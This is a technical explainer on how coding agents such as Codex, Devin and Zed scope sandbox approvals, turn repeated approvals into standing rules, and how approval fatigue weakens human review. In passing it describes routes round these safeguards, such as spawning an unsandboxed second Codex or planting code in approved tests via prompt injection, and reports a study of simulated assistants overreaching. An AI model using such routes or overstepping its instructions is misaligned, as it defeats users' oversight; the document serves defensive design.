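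## Setting how long and how widely an approval applies

An answer to an escalation request can also settle later requests. An approval's scope is the commands, resources and period of time it covers. A user who allows `registry.npmjs.org` for only one run of `npm install` will see the same question on the next run. Allowing it permanently creates a standing rule, which is a saved decision that settles later cases without a new request.

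### One run, one session or for good

Zed lets the user approve a request for one action, for the rest of the current thread (a single conversation with the agent) or always. *feat: include available decisions in command approval requests*, a change to Codex's code, lists similar choices for Codex. Pkg Stats' *opencode-landstrip* describes a plugin that adds the Landstrip sandbox to another coding agent, opencode, and offers two permanent options instead of one.

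| Product | Shortest approval | Middle | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zed | One action | Current thread | Saved in `settings.json` |
| Codex | One command | Current session | A saved rule for a command or a host |
| opencode-landstrip | Once | Current session | Saved for one project or for all projects |

The project option is useful because often only one project needs a particular kind of access. For example, a web shop may be the only project on the machine that needs its payment provider's test server. However, opencode-landstrip merges a project's lists with the global ones, so a globally allowed host stays allowed even if the project's list omits it. The tool also keeps the project's approvals in a file inside the project, where sandboxed commands can write by default. A harness that stores approvals there has to protect the file, or a command could approve its own future requests.

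Zed recommends one-time approval for unfamiliar commands, and the longer options only for access that the user expects to need again.

An approval option can cover less than its name suggests. OpenClaw, an agent program that can run Codex, has an option called `allow-always`. According to OpenClaw's documentation, this option remembers one exact request in one directory, and only for a limited period within the session.

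Products also differ in what they save. Suppose the sandbox blocks npm from writing to its cache and the user picks the permanent option. Zed then lets every sandboxed command write to `~/.npm` but keeps them all in the sandbox. In Codex, a saved command rule for `npm install` covers only commands that start with those words, but it lets them and npm's install scripts run outside the sandbox, which is much less safe in this case.

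### Exact matches and prefix rules

The narrowest way to remember a command's approval is to require an exact match. Codex's code originally described session approval as covering a later command only if it had the same text and ran in the same directory. For file edits, *codex-rs* describes a session list of absolute file paths, which includes both the old and new paths when the agent renames a file.

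The directory matters because a saved grant can contain relative terms. If a user allows writes to "the current directory" while the agent is in `/home/alice/shop`, that phrase refers to a different directory once the agent moves to `/home/alice`. bolinfest (2026) describes an April change that ties such session grants in Codex to the directory of the original request. The change also ties relative denials to that directory, since they could otherwise stop protecting the files they were written for.

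Exact matching is safe but irritating. A user who approves `pytest tests/unit`, which runs a project's unit tests, gets a new prompt when the agent adds `-x` to stop at the first failure. A prefix rule avoids this prompt by matching every command that begins with the same words. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits the command into a list of arguments and compares them with the rule's pattern from the left. A match leads to one of three decisions: `allow` runs the command outside the sandbox without a prompt, `prompt` asks each time, and `forbidden` refuses. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision.

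A shell can join several commands in one line, so Codex splits simple chains before it applies the rules. If the user has allowed `git add`, the line `git add . && rm -rf /` doesn't run automatically, because Codex checks the deletion separately. Codex treats a line that contains variables, wildcards or redirection to a file as a single command that begins with `bash -lc`, so a rule for `git add` no longer matches. With an `allow` rule, the worst result is an extra prompt, but a `forbidden` rule for `rm` won't match a deletion inside such a line.

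### What `python` permits

The table compares three approvals a user might give after an agent asks to run `pytest tests/unit` or the equivalent `python -m pytest tests/unit`.

| Later command | Exact match for `pytest tests/unit` | Prefix `pytest tests/unit` | Prefix `python` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pytest tests/unit` | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |
| `pytest tests/unit -x` | Not covered | Allowed | Not covered |
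| `pytest -x tests/unit` | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| `python -m pytest tests/unit` | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed |
| `python -m pip install` with any package | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed |
| `python cleanup.py`, a script the agent has just written | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed |

A Python program can read and delete files, send data and start other programs. The agent can write any such program and run it with a command that starts with `python`, so the third rule amounts to permanent full escalation for anything the agent tries to do.

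The `pytest` prefix is far narrower, but it does not limit later arguments. For example, `pytest tests/unit --basetemp=/home/alice/photos` would delete everything in the photo folder, because pytest clears the directory it receives for temporary files. The tests are also Python code in a folder the agent can edit, so an agent following a prompt injection could put harmful code in a test and then run the approved command. Even the exact match would allow this. The narrower rule therefore protects mainly against accidents. Protecting against hostile code requires keeping pytest in the sandbox and granting access to the one file or host the tests need.

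Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had allowed every command beginning with `python`. They give no percentage, and OpenAI's staff may not be typical, though they presumably understand the risk better than most users. The paper links such broad rules to frustration with approval prompts for routine work, including simple Python scripts. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second copy of Codex with approvals and the sandbox turned off. The first copy could then get around any of its own limits by passing the task to the second.

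OpenAI advises users to prefer precise prefixes such as `cargo test` or `pnpm run lint` to broad ones such as `python` or `curl`, and warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary" that its reviewer is meant to guard. The advice is sound, but both recommended commands have the same weakness as `pytest`. `cargo test` runs the project's code, and `pnpm run lint` runs whatever the project's `package.json` defines as "lint". A better model is a rule in OpenAI's settings for `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which display proposed code changes from GitHub without having to run code from the project.

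### Saving a rule after a command fails in the sandbox

Codex used to offer "don't ask again for commands that start with…" only when it had flagged a command for approval before running it. A December 2025 change recorded in *Agent IDE* added the option to prompts that appear after a command fails in the sandbox.

A failed attempt is a convenient time to offer a rule, since it suggests that the command needs access the sandbox doesn't allow. But the rule can be much broader than the evidence supports, because the sandbox may have blocked only one file, while the saved rule lets every later command with the same prefix run without the sandbox. Codex can also misclassify an ordinary failure as a block. If `git push` fails because of a rejected key, for example, the user may permanently exempt the command from the sandbox and still be unable to push.

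The quality of the suggested prefix then matters a lot. Hurd's *codex-execpolicy* (2026) describes a January change that let the model choose the prefix, which Codex had previously derived mechanically. A model can suggest a sensible prefix, such as `pytest tests/unit`, but it can also suggest an overly broad one, such as `python`. *chore(core) Restrict model-suggested rules* later hid 46 poor suggestions from users, including `python`, `bash`, `git`, `sudo` and `node`.

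The filter hides only exact matches, so it hides `python` and `python -c` but not `python -m`, which can install packages. The original list includes `bash -lc` but not `bash -c`. The filter also doesn't remove existing rules, so anyone who had already allowed `python` kept that rule.

#### Keeping the sandbox settings with the approval

An approval can accidentally widen if the harness stores the answer without its conditions. Bolin's *feat: include sandbox config with escalation request* describes such a fault in how Codex handled skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can use. A skill can declare the permissions its scripts need. Before the February 2026 change, an approval could make Codex rerun a script but couldn't include the sandbox settings for the new run.

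When a skill's script declared that it needed to write to one folder and the user approved it for the session, the script could lose the sandbox that limited it to that folder, either on the rerun or when Codex reused the approval later. A script that declared nothing could also run without a sandbox. In both cases, Codex treated the user's approval to run the script as approval for full escalation.

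Part of the cause was an empty value in the code that had more than one meaning. Bolin replaced it with three explicit choices that match Codex's three settings for a command. Codex now keeps the chosen permissions with the approval, including when it reuses a session approval.

Docs.rs' *landstrip* separates an agent's permission to use a tool from the sandbox's permission to reach files and the network, so approving a tool doesn't bypass the sandbox's limits. Write denials also take precedence over allowed folders, so a saved grant for a project need not allow writes to its `.env` file.

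### Building policy from recorded behaviour

Systrace, a tool from the early 2000s that limited the system calls a program could make, already turned past requests into saved rules. *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) describes two ways to write Systrace's policies. In a training run, the tool let the program work normally and added a rule for each new call. In interactive use, it paused the program at any call the policy didn't cover, and the user could allow the call, refuse it or add a rule.

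Exact rules were often too narrow. If a program created a temporary file called `/tmp/confJ31A69`, the training run produced a rule for that name, which didn't match on the next run because the last six characters were random. Provos fixed this by changing the rule to `/tmp/conf*`. The wider rule works on every run, but it also covers any other program's file whose path begins with `/tmp/conf`.

Monkey.org, a company that gave customers accounts on shared Unix machines, made policies for about 250 applications with this method and used them to confine more than 200 users. On average, a policy allowed 71 of the several hundred system calls that Unix systems usually offer.

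#### One log line becomes one rule

SELinux, a Linux security module, gives every process and file a label called a type, and its rules state which process types may do what to which file types. A tool called `audit2allow` reads the log of denials and writes rules that would have allowed them. Red Hat's *Allowing Access* works through a denial of `certwatch`, a program that warns about expiring certificates. Shortened, the log entry is:

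`denied { write } comm="certwatch" name="cache" scontext=certwatch_t tcontext=var_t tclass=dir`

From this, `audit2allow` produces:

`allow certwatch_t var_t:dir write;`

The rule keeps the process type, the target's type, the kind of object and the operation, but drops the directory's name, `cache`. SELinux will now let `certwatch` write to any directory of type `var_t`, which on Red Hat's systems includes `/srv`, where some administrators keep websites. The rule may not fix the fault, because `certwatch` was trying to create a directory, which requires further permissions. The next run would probably produce another denial and another rule.

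Red Hat warns that these rules may allow more than a program needs, and recommends asking other SELinux users to review them. Its newer guide, *Troubleshooting problems related to SELinux*, advises against starting with `audit2allow`. The administrator should first check whether a file has the wrong label. If a web server can't read a site in `/srv/myweb`, giving that folder the label for web content lets the server read it without also granting access to everything else of type `var_t`.

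#### Widening a path with one key

AppArmor's *aa-logprof* tool reads the log, suggests changes to a program's profile (its policy) and lets the user allow, deny or ignore each one. The user can also press `g` to widen a path. Three presses change `/usr/share/themes/foo/bar/baz.gif` to `/usr/share/themes/**`, which covers every file under that folder. That may be reasonable for theme images, but in a home directory the same three presses could extend access from one file to all of Alice's documents.

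Such a rule is hard to reverse. When the user accepts a broad path, `aa-logprof` deletes the narrower entries it covers, so the profile no longer shows which files the program originally needed. The default answer also depends on the profile's mode. It is to deny if AppArmor was blocking violations and to allow if it was only recording them. In the second case, a user who keeps pressing Enter will approve everything the program did.

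### Unwanted behaviour and missing access

A recording shows what a program did during a particular period, which can differ from what it should do. Provos assumed that the program under training contained no malicious code and handled only harmless data. With `npm install`, a training run would create a permanent rule letting the install script read the cloud credentials. Building rules from denials has a similar problem, because the sandbox blocks the first attempt, but if someone feeds the whole log to a tool like `audit2allow`, the new rules allow the next attempt. Red Hat's guide warns that a request for major privileges may mean that an attacker has taken control of the program.

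Harmless applications and system libraries also often probe for more access than they need, according to Red Hat's *Fixing Problems*. If the program works despite the denial, the access should stay blocked. For these cases, the manual page *audit2allow* (Srivastava and Walsh, 2010) suggests a `dontaudit` rule, which stops SELinux from logging the denial. This makes later troubleshooting harder, because the rule still hides the denial if it later causes a problem.

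The opposite error is to leave out access that a program rarely needs. A NetBSD (2002) mailing-list discussion of Systrace gave the example of name servers, which translate hostnames into network addresses. A computer normally contacts the first server on its list and tries the next only if the first is down. One participant therefore expected that getting a program's rules right would take far more work than Systrace's supporters thought. Provos replied that policies converged very quickly on normal behaviour, and that a new one took a few minutes.

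Both could be right, because a few minutes of normal behaviour will rarely include a server failure. Provos accepted in his 2003 paper that training misses some legitimate actions, and he relied on interactive prompts to handle them. But Systrace could also enforce a finished policy without prompting anyone, and it would then block the backup server during the outage when it was needed.

### Turning repeated approvals into a standing rule

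Repeated approvals are better evidence than a raw log because someone accepted each request, though perhaps without reading it. The following procedure uses them cautiously, and its numbers are reasonable but untested starting points.

1. *Set a threshold.* The harness proposes a rule after three approvals of the same access in separate sessions within a month, with no refusals. It counts the resource instead of the command's text, because `npm install` and `npm ci` both need `registry.npmjs.org`. Requiring separate sessions stops an agent that retries in a loop from reaching the threshold in five minutes. For Codex, saved Auto-review transcripts can supply some of the history.

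2. *Narrow the rule.* The draft covers only what the approved requests had in common, such as one host for one project, and keeps the command in the sandbox. If the product can save only a command prefix, the draft uses the longest one that fits. Codex rules can include examples that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule. For the unit tests, `pytest tests/unit -x` should match and `pytest tests/integration` should not.

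3. *Have a person check it.* The agent may draft the rule, but a person reads the exact text and decides. The harness should test the draft against requests that reviewers previously refused. If it would have allowed any of them, it is too broad. `codex execpolicy check` can test individual commands, and Landstrip's `policy resolve` prints the combined policy, which helps when several small grants add up to a large one.

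4. *Add an expiry date.* Ninety days is long enough to avoid constant renewals. OpenAI's list of fields for a Codex rule includes no expiry date, so a team would have to put the date in the `justification` field and use a separate script to remove old rules.

5. *Remove unused rules.* The harness records when each rule last settled a request and deletes it after 30 days without use. Rules also need recognisable names. Red Hat recommends starting the names of local SELinux modules with `local_`, so that an administrator can list them together and remove any of them with one command.

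The last step would delete a rule for a backup server, which may go unused for a year. A person can exempt such a rule by writing down the reason and a date for the next review. For most other rules, a mistaken deletion causes only one extra prompt, provided someone is there to answer it.

Some access should never become a standing rule through repetition. Three harmless runs of a script outside the sandbox are weak evidence that a fourth will be harmless, because the agent may have changed the script in between. The same applies to reading credentials and publishing a release, where one wrong approval can do lasting damage.

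## Comparing approval after a block with a policy written in advance

A policy written on a project's first day can contain exactly the same lines as a standing rule built from past approvals, but its author has to predict what access commands will need. Someone who waits for blocks learns this from the failures, but has to be there to answer each request.

### The case for writing the policy first

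A team can review and share a policy file like any other code, and test it before an agent runs anything. Without a shared file, twenty developers may each answer the same request for access to the npm registry, and one of them may well choose full escalation.

A person who writes the policy in advance also decides under less pressure, because no unfinished work depends on the answer. Someone who gets a request halfway through an installation knows that refusing will stop the work.

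A rule about paths also leaves little to interpret. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares a rule that allows reads inside `/project` with a model judging whether reading `/etc/passwd` helps to fix a bug in a web app. A program can check the rule instantly, but the model has to make assumptions about what the user wants, and an attacker can try to influence its answer.

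Finally, a finished policy needs nobody present, which matters most for overnight and automated work.

#### Codex permission profiles

Permission profiles, a beta feature in OpenAI's Codex, replace its older sandbox settings. A profile is a named policy that covers files and network hosts. Codex has three built in: `:read-only`; `:workspace`, which also allows writes in the project and temporary folders; and `:danger-full-access`, which removes the sandbox's restrictions. Users can write their own, usually by extending one of the first two.

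Here is an invented profile for the JavaScript project in the `npm install` example, assuming that the cloud credentials are in `~/.aws`:

```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop.filesystem]
"~/.npm" = "write"
"~/.aws" = "deny"

[permissions.shop.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.shop.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

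With this profile, npm can fill its cache and download packages in a single run, without a request for more access, and the install script still can't read the credentials. The author can check both results beforehand, because Codex has a command that runs any program under a chosen profile, with no agent involved.

Reviewers need to read the whole file because the rules interact. A more specific path overrides a broader one, so a profile can deny `~/Documents` and still allow writes to `~/Documents/codex`. If two rules name the same path, the denial takes precedence. Patterns need extra care on Linux, where Codex looks for files that match a rule such as `**/*.env` before it starts the sandbox. The profile's author may have to limit how many folders deep Codex searches, and a `.env` file containing passwords below that depth would stay readable.

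A company's administrator can also list the profiles that staff may use. Codex then rejects any profile that isn't on the list, including those OpenAI adds in later versions.

A profile alone doesn't stop the agent from asking for more access. OpenAI notes that approved escalations follow their own controls, so a user who approves full escalation for `npm install` gives the script access to the credentials again. To set access entirely in advance, the user has to combine the profile with the approval policy `never`.

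#### Devin's excluded commands

Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, lets users decide in advance which commands may run outside the sandbox. Its documentation describes three lists. Commands on the `allow` list run outside the sandbox automatically, those on the `ask` list run outside it after the user approves, and those on the `deny` list always stay inside. In the documentation's example, `git status` is on the `allow` list, `git push` is on the `ask` list and `git tag` is on the `deny` list. Commands that are on no list or that Devin can't parse also stay in the sandbox.

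If several rules in one file match, Devin uses the most specific rule. If a user's rule and a team's rule disagree, it uses the stricter one. An administrator can therefore deny every command except GitHub's `gh` tool, and users can't add exceptions in their own files.

These lists are easy to review because each line names a command and an outcome. However, they grant full escalation rather than access to named resources, and the author approves it before seeing what the command will do. Even `git status` can start another program if Git's configuration specifies one. An agent that can edit that configuration could use the exemption to run its own code outside the sandbox.

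Devin handles other access differently. If the user approves writes to a new path during a session, later commands can write there too. But a path that the user's rules hide from reading stays hidden for the whole session, even if someone approves access to it. This is a good division because a missing write permission usually just delays the work, while a secret can't be taken back once a program has read it and sent it elsewhere.

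### The case for waiting for a block

The best argument against writing the policy first is that the author has to guess which permissions commands will need, and may not notice granting too many. A missing permission makes a command fail, so someone adds it, but an unnecessary one causes no failure and can stay in the file for years. Authors who want to avoid failures therefore have a reason to allow too much. For example, someone who doesn't know where npm keeps its cache might allow writes to the entire home directory.

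A blocked operation removes part of that guesswork by showing which folder or host the command tried to reach on this machine, so the user can grant access to that and nothing else. The reviewer still has to decide whether the command should have it, as with the install script's attempt to read the credentials.

Wang and colleagues argue that no user can specify every permission before an agent starts, because the agent finds new sub-goals as it works and its environment changes. Suppose an agent is fixing a failed test and finds that a change in a library caused the failure. The library's documentation is on a site nobody listed. If the agent can request access after the block, the user could approve the site in seconds. Under a policy written in advance, the agent has to work without the documentation or stop.

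Having a language model write the rules doesn't remove the difficulty. Wang and colleagues cite a result for AgentSpec, which uses a language model to generate the rules that constrain an agent. The generated rules included about 71% of the necessary constraints.

### The case for asking before the command runs

The harness can also request approval for a command's access after the model has written the command but before it starts. Whoever predicts what access it needs then knows the exact command and the project, and so has much less to guess than someone writing a policy in advance. No half-finished work has to be repeated, and one request can cover both the cache and the registry.

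Asking first can also cover actions that the sandbox allows. If the policy permits connections to the npm registry, `npm publish` can release a package to the public without being blocked, so a harness that requests approval only after a block will never prompt the user about it. With a rule that always prompts for `npm publish`, the user can decide before the package is released.

The weakness of requesting access before a command runs is that the reviewer sees only a prediction that the sandbox will block it. If the model asks for full escalation to run a command that would have worked in the sandbox, nothing in the request shows that the access is unnecessary.

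### How Codex changed when it asks

Codex has used all of these designs. OpenAI has removed two of Codex's approval policies since 2025, and it gave reasons for some of the changes.

#### From asking on failure to asking on request

An early Codex policy, `on-failure`, was the simplest form of approval after a block. Codex ran every command in the sandbox without asking. If a command failed, Codex asked the user to approve running it again with no sandbox.

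A later change, *Add OnRequest approval_policy*, introduced `on-request`. Its summary describes it as an experiment in which the model knows the sandbox's limits and decides when to ask to leave it. The evidence at that point was some local testing, which the developer thought had gone well.

Under the new policy, when a command failed in the sandbox, Codex returned the error to the model without prompting the user. The model could then request full escalation, try another approach or give up. It could also ask for escalation before running a command. Its instructions listed actions that needed more access, such as using the network, and gave `git commit`, `npm install`, `cargo build` and `cargo test` as examples. But `cargo test` can often run offline once a project's dependencies are on the machine, so a model that closely followed this rather broad list would have asked for full escalation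 when the sandbox was enough.

OpenAI deprecated `on-failure` on 12 February 2026. Hurd (2026), in *chore(core) Deprecate approval_policy*, gave two reasons: it generally "performs worse than `on-request`", and the team wanted to focus on fewer sandbox configurations. Hurd published no figures and didn't say whether "worse" meant more prompts, fewer finished tasks or weaker security. One likely problem is that `on-failure` relied on the harness to recognise a block, and Codex's early checks mistook many ordinary failures for blocks. A model that reads the error can often tell that a test failed because of a bug rather than a block.

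OpenAI's changelog for Codex 0.143.0 lists the removal of `on-failure` but gives no further reason. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.143.0-alpha.11* (2026) dates the removal to a test release on 24 June.

OpenAI still supports approval after a block. Under `on-request`, a command can fail in the sandbox and lead to an approval request. The model now decides whether to make that request, which the harness previously made automatically.

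#### The end of `untrusted`

In an old README, OpenAI lists `untrusted` as Codex's default policy, together with a read-only sandbox. Under this policy, Codex ran only commands on a known-safe list without asking. The policy was originally called `unless-allow-listed`. Bolin (2025, *chore*) renamed it in June 2025 because "trusted" seemed a more accurate word for such commands than "safe".

OpenAI retired Codex's `untrusted` approval policy in version 0.149.0 on 20 August 2026. According to Crosley (2026), *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, Codex now refuses to start a session if the user's settings still contain the policy. OpenAI also removed the list of known-safe commands. Users can still mark a project as untrusted, which is a separate setting. In those projects, Codex now asks before running any command unless a saved rule allows it.

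OpenAI's release notes give only the title of the change. The parts of the developers' description that Crosley quotes explain what changed but not why. Possible reasons include the February goal of supporting fewer configurations and the difficulty of keeping a list of safe commands accurate, but neither is a stated reason.

In a writable project, `untrusted` made Codex ask before running any command that might change something. Some users lost that check, because `on-request` lets Codex run such commands without asking as long as they stay in the sandbox. Crosley found no direct replacement and suggests writing rules that prompt for particular commands, or making the sandbox read-only.

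Codex now offers `on-request`, `never` and `granular` policies. The `granular` policy prompts the user about requests in the categories they select and automatically rejects requests in the others.

### What other agent systems use

Few products rely on a single design. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026:

| Mechanism | Systems |
|---|---|
| Limits that users configure, such as permitted folders | 16 |
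| Approval of individual actions during a run | 15 |
| Rules that users write | 14 |

Since there were only 21 systems, at least ten must have had both configured limits and approval during a run.

This agreement between companies doesn't show how well their features protect anyone, because companies copy each other and choose features that customers will tolerate. Wang and colleagues read too much into it when they treat it as a natural experiment that supports human involvement. Their survey also found no system that uses a model to check actions against the user's intent. This is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, which both judge whether the user's request covers an action and were both available by the end of that April.

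In their survey, Wang and colleagues also rate the designs by the effort they demand and the security they offer. They rate approval during a run high on both, and written rules high on effort and moderate to high on security. These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement, and the security of an approval depends on what people approve.

### Yan's study of rules set in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared what people approved under three permission designs. The study took place in August 2026 with 113 participants who didn't work in the software industry.

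Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting email to taking a trip to the airport. The participant's instructions required 11 of the actions. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond them. In these, the assistant tried to phone the airport, buy travel insurance and a lounge pass, delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions and private messages, and announce the trip publicly.

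Yan assigned each participant to one of three designs:

- *Approval of each action.* The participant allowed or denied all 18.
- *Review by a model.* A model let eight actions run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- *Rules set in advance.* The participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

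| | Approval of each action | Review by a model | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with a reviewing model, but that difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the required actions.

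The rules did cut the number of prompts by about 40%. They didn't reliably save time, because participants also had to set them.

#### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. Most of the rules therefore left the decision until an action came up. Under the "ask" rules, participants reviewed 199 overreach actions and approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants explicitly approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that ran.

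The rules that settled the decision in advance worked better, blocking 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered (67%). This isn't a fair test of firm rules, since the people who chose "never" might have refused anyway, but it does show that the weak result came mainly from the prompts.

The results for private information are the most striking. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate. Only 10 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and then approved about 70% of the requests. Choosing "ask" was reasonable because participants didn't know what would come up that day, but it gave them little protection.

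The reason people with rules approved more at the prompts is less clear. Part of the gap may come from selection, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it and so had none to refuse. But selection can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which includes automatic refusals. People may also have felt that the rules were already protecting them, but the study can't test this.

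#### What the study leaves open for coding agents

Yan didn't test approval after a block. The study had no sandbox, no command failed, and every prompt came before the action. Its design in which people approved each action is therefore an extreme form of asking first. A prompt after a block would have shown participants that the assistant had already tried something outside its limits, which might have made them more suspicious or more eager to finish the task.

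Yan also excluded software workers, and developers may judge a request for `~/.npm` better than the public judges a request to read bank transactions. The study's four categories were much broader than a typical sandbox rule. A sandbox profile can allow one host and deny another, but "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the participant had asked for and the lounge pass nobody had asked for. Participants also had no money or data at stake.

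Assignment to the groups wasn't entirely random either. Yan recruited extra people for the group with rules after the first round, and 19 of its 35 members joined then. The result holds without them, since the gap between the group with rules and the group that approved each action was 25.0 points among first-round participants.

One lesson that probably carries over is that a rule that requires approval postpones the decision until someone tries to run the command, even if the rule is in a policy file. Devin's `ask` list and the `prompt` rules in Codex are useful for commands such as `git push`, where the details matter each time. A team that puts most of its commands under such rules will get the same protection as it would from an approval system.

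### What Android's change of permissions adds

There was a similar debate earlier about phone apps. Older versions of Android showed an app's permissions when the user installed it, and the user had to accept all of them or do without the app. Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, apps have had to ask for sensitive permissions, such as camera access, while running.

Yan draws on two studies of the older design, citing a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues for the point that people may overlook or misunderstand Android permissions, and a 2015 field study by Wijesekera and colleagues for the point that whether an action is acceptable can depend on its context. For example, someone may be happy for a map app to use their location during a journey but not overnight.

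Both findings support asking for access later, when the user can see why it is needed. A request for camera access makes more sense just after the user taps a button to take a photo, just as a request for `~/.npm` makes more sense once npm has failed to write there.

However, Android's old list was an unusually bad advance policy. The app's developer wrote it, and the user could not edit it or refuse individual permissions. A team that writes its own Codex profile can do both. Android's history is therefore a reason not to present users with someone else's long list at the start of a session, but it is much weaker evidence against a policy that a team writes, tests and maintains itself.

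Even in the newer design, Android typically applied the user's first answer to later uses, so a permission that made sense for one photo could still apply months later in a different context. A permanent approval in a coding agent has the same problem.

### When writing a policy saves time

The time a policy saves depends on how many requests it prevents and how long each would have taken. In Yan's study, participants who set rules spent about 9 seconds on each prompt. That is a reasonable first estimate, but a developer who checks a path or an unfamiliar host will take longer.

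Suppose it takes 20 minutes to write and test a profile like the one above. That is 1,200 seconds, so the policy has to prevent 1,200 / *s* requests if each would cost *s* seconds:

| Assumed cost of one request | Requests the policy must prevent |
|---|---|
| 9 seconds to answer | 134 |
| 39 seconds, if a rerun also adds a 30-second wait | 31 |
| 2 minutes, if the interruption also breaks the user's concentration | 10 |

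In the `npm install` example, the profile prevents two requests per installation, one for the cache and one for the registry. If the user would otherwise approve each request for one run only, and the agent installs packages ten times a day, the profile prevents 20 requests a day. At 9 seconds each, that saves three minutes a day, which makes up for the time spent writing the policy in seven working days. For a prototype abandoned after five installations, it prevents ten requests and saves 90 seconds, so the policy wasn't worth writing unless each interruption was very disruptive.

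The user could instead approve the same two requests permanently, which would take only 18 seconds in total. Counting only the time to answer prompts, about 67 developers would then have to use a shared policy to make up for the 20 minutes spent on it. Saving time is therefore a weak reason to write a policy for ordinary supervised work, provided the product can save narrow grants. Review, consistency and protecting particular files are better reasons.

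A block can delay a job much longer when nobody is present to approve access. If an agent starts at 11 pm, hits a block ten minutes later and waits until 8 am for an answer, it loses almost nine hours. A policy that takes 20 minutes to write and prevents the block saves more time than that on the first night. An incomplete policy could still leave the job blocked overnight, so it makes sense to run the job once during the day, see what the sandbox blocks, and add the permissions that the job should have.

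None of these figures includes the harm from a wrong approval. The damage from a leaked cloud key could easily outweigh the time spent on all the prompts in the table, so comparing times only makes sense between designs that protect the same secrets.

### Matching the design to the work

Most teams will want to combine the two. In its own network policy for Codex, OpenAI allows the destinations it expects, blocks those it doesn't want Codex to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The balance between written rules and approval should depend on how predictable the work is and whether anyone is available to answer requests. In all three cases below, the policy should forbid access to credentials from the start.

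| Work | Main design | Reason | What to do about other access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended jobs | Up-front policy that refuses all further requests | Nobody can answer, and a stalled job can lose a whole night | Have the agent report the missing permission; a person decides before the next run |
| Repeated builds | Shared policy, drafted from the blocks in a few supervised runs | The same folders and hosts come up each time, so observed needs are a good guide | Ask after a block for a new host; ask before publishing a release |
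| Exploratory work | Restrictive default sandbox with narrow, one-time approval after a block | Nobody can predict the needs, and many will never come up again | Ask before commands that the user can't undo or safely repeat |

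## User attention and approval fatigue

Requiring a person to approve escalation requests protects the machine only if that person reads them. Approval fatigue is the decline in how carefully people read requests as they accumulate. A user may check the first few requests to run `npm test` word by word. By the thirtieth, every earlier one has been harmless, the prompt looks familiar, and allowing it is the quickest way back to work. If the next request is for access to `~/.aws` instead of `~/.npm`, the user may allow it before noticing the difference. Betts and colleagues say the problem gets worse when engineers run several agents at once and switch between their prompts.

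Some users turn off permission prompts altogether. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, which users often turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Another cause, found in 31 reports, was a prompt that showed the command but not what it would do to the files. All 290 reports describe failures, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to one.

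### Fatigue, time pressure, missing knowledge and trust

A person can approve a dangerous request for reasons other than fatigue, and asking less often won't fix all of them.

| Reason | How to recognise it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The same person catches less after many requests | Fewer requests |
| Time pressure | Care drops near a deadline, even on the first request | Letting the request wait |
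| Lack of expertise or information | The person reads carefully and still misjudges | A clearer account of the effect, or another reviewer |
| Justified trust | The person checks less because such requests really are safe | A narrow standing rule |

Anthropic's study of paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command, offers some evidence of fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These figures compare different people, so some of the drop may be because those who reached 50 prompts had been approving quickly all along.

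*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Time pressure of this kind can affect even the first request of the day.

Missing information can be as harmful as fatigue. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an office assistant, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55% of the bad requests, compared with 32.5% for those who also saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. Fatigue has little time to build up over 12 decisions, so the first group probably made many of its mistakes because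 the prompt left out information they needed.

Trust is the hardest to separate from fatigue, because both make people approve more and check less. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from coding agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and their comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

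Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, because someone who had only come to trust the agents should still inspect their code as closely as before. But better code would also leave less to comment on, and the researchers had no measure of whether the code had improved.

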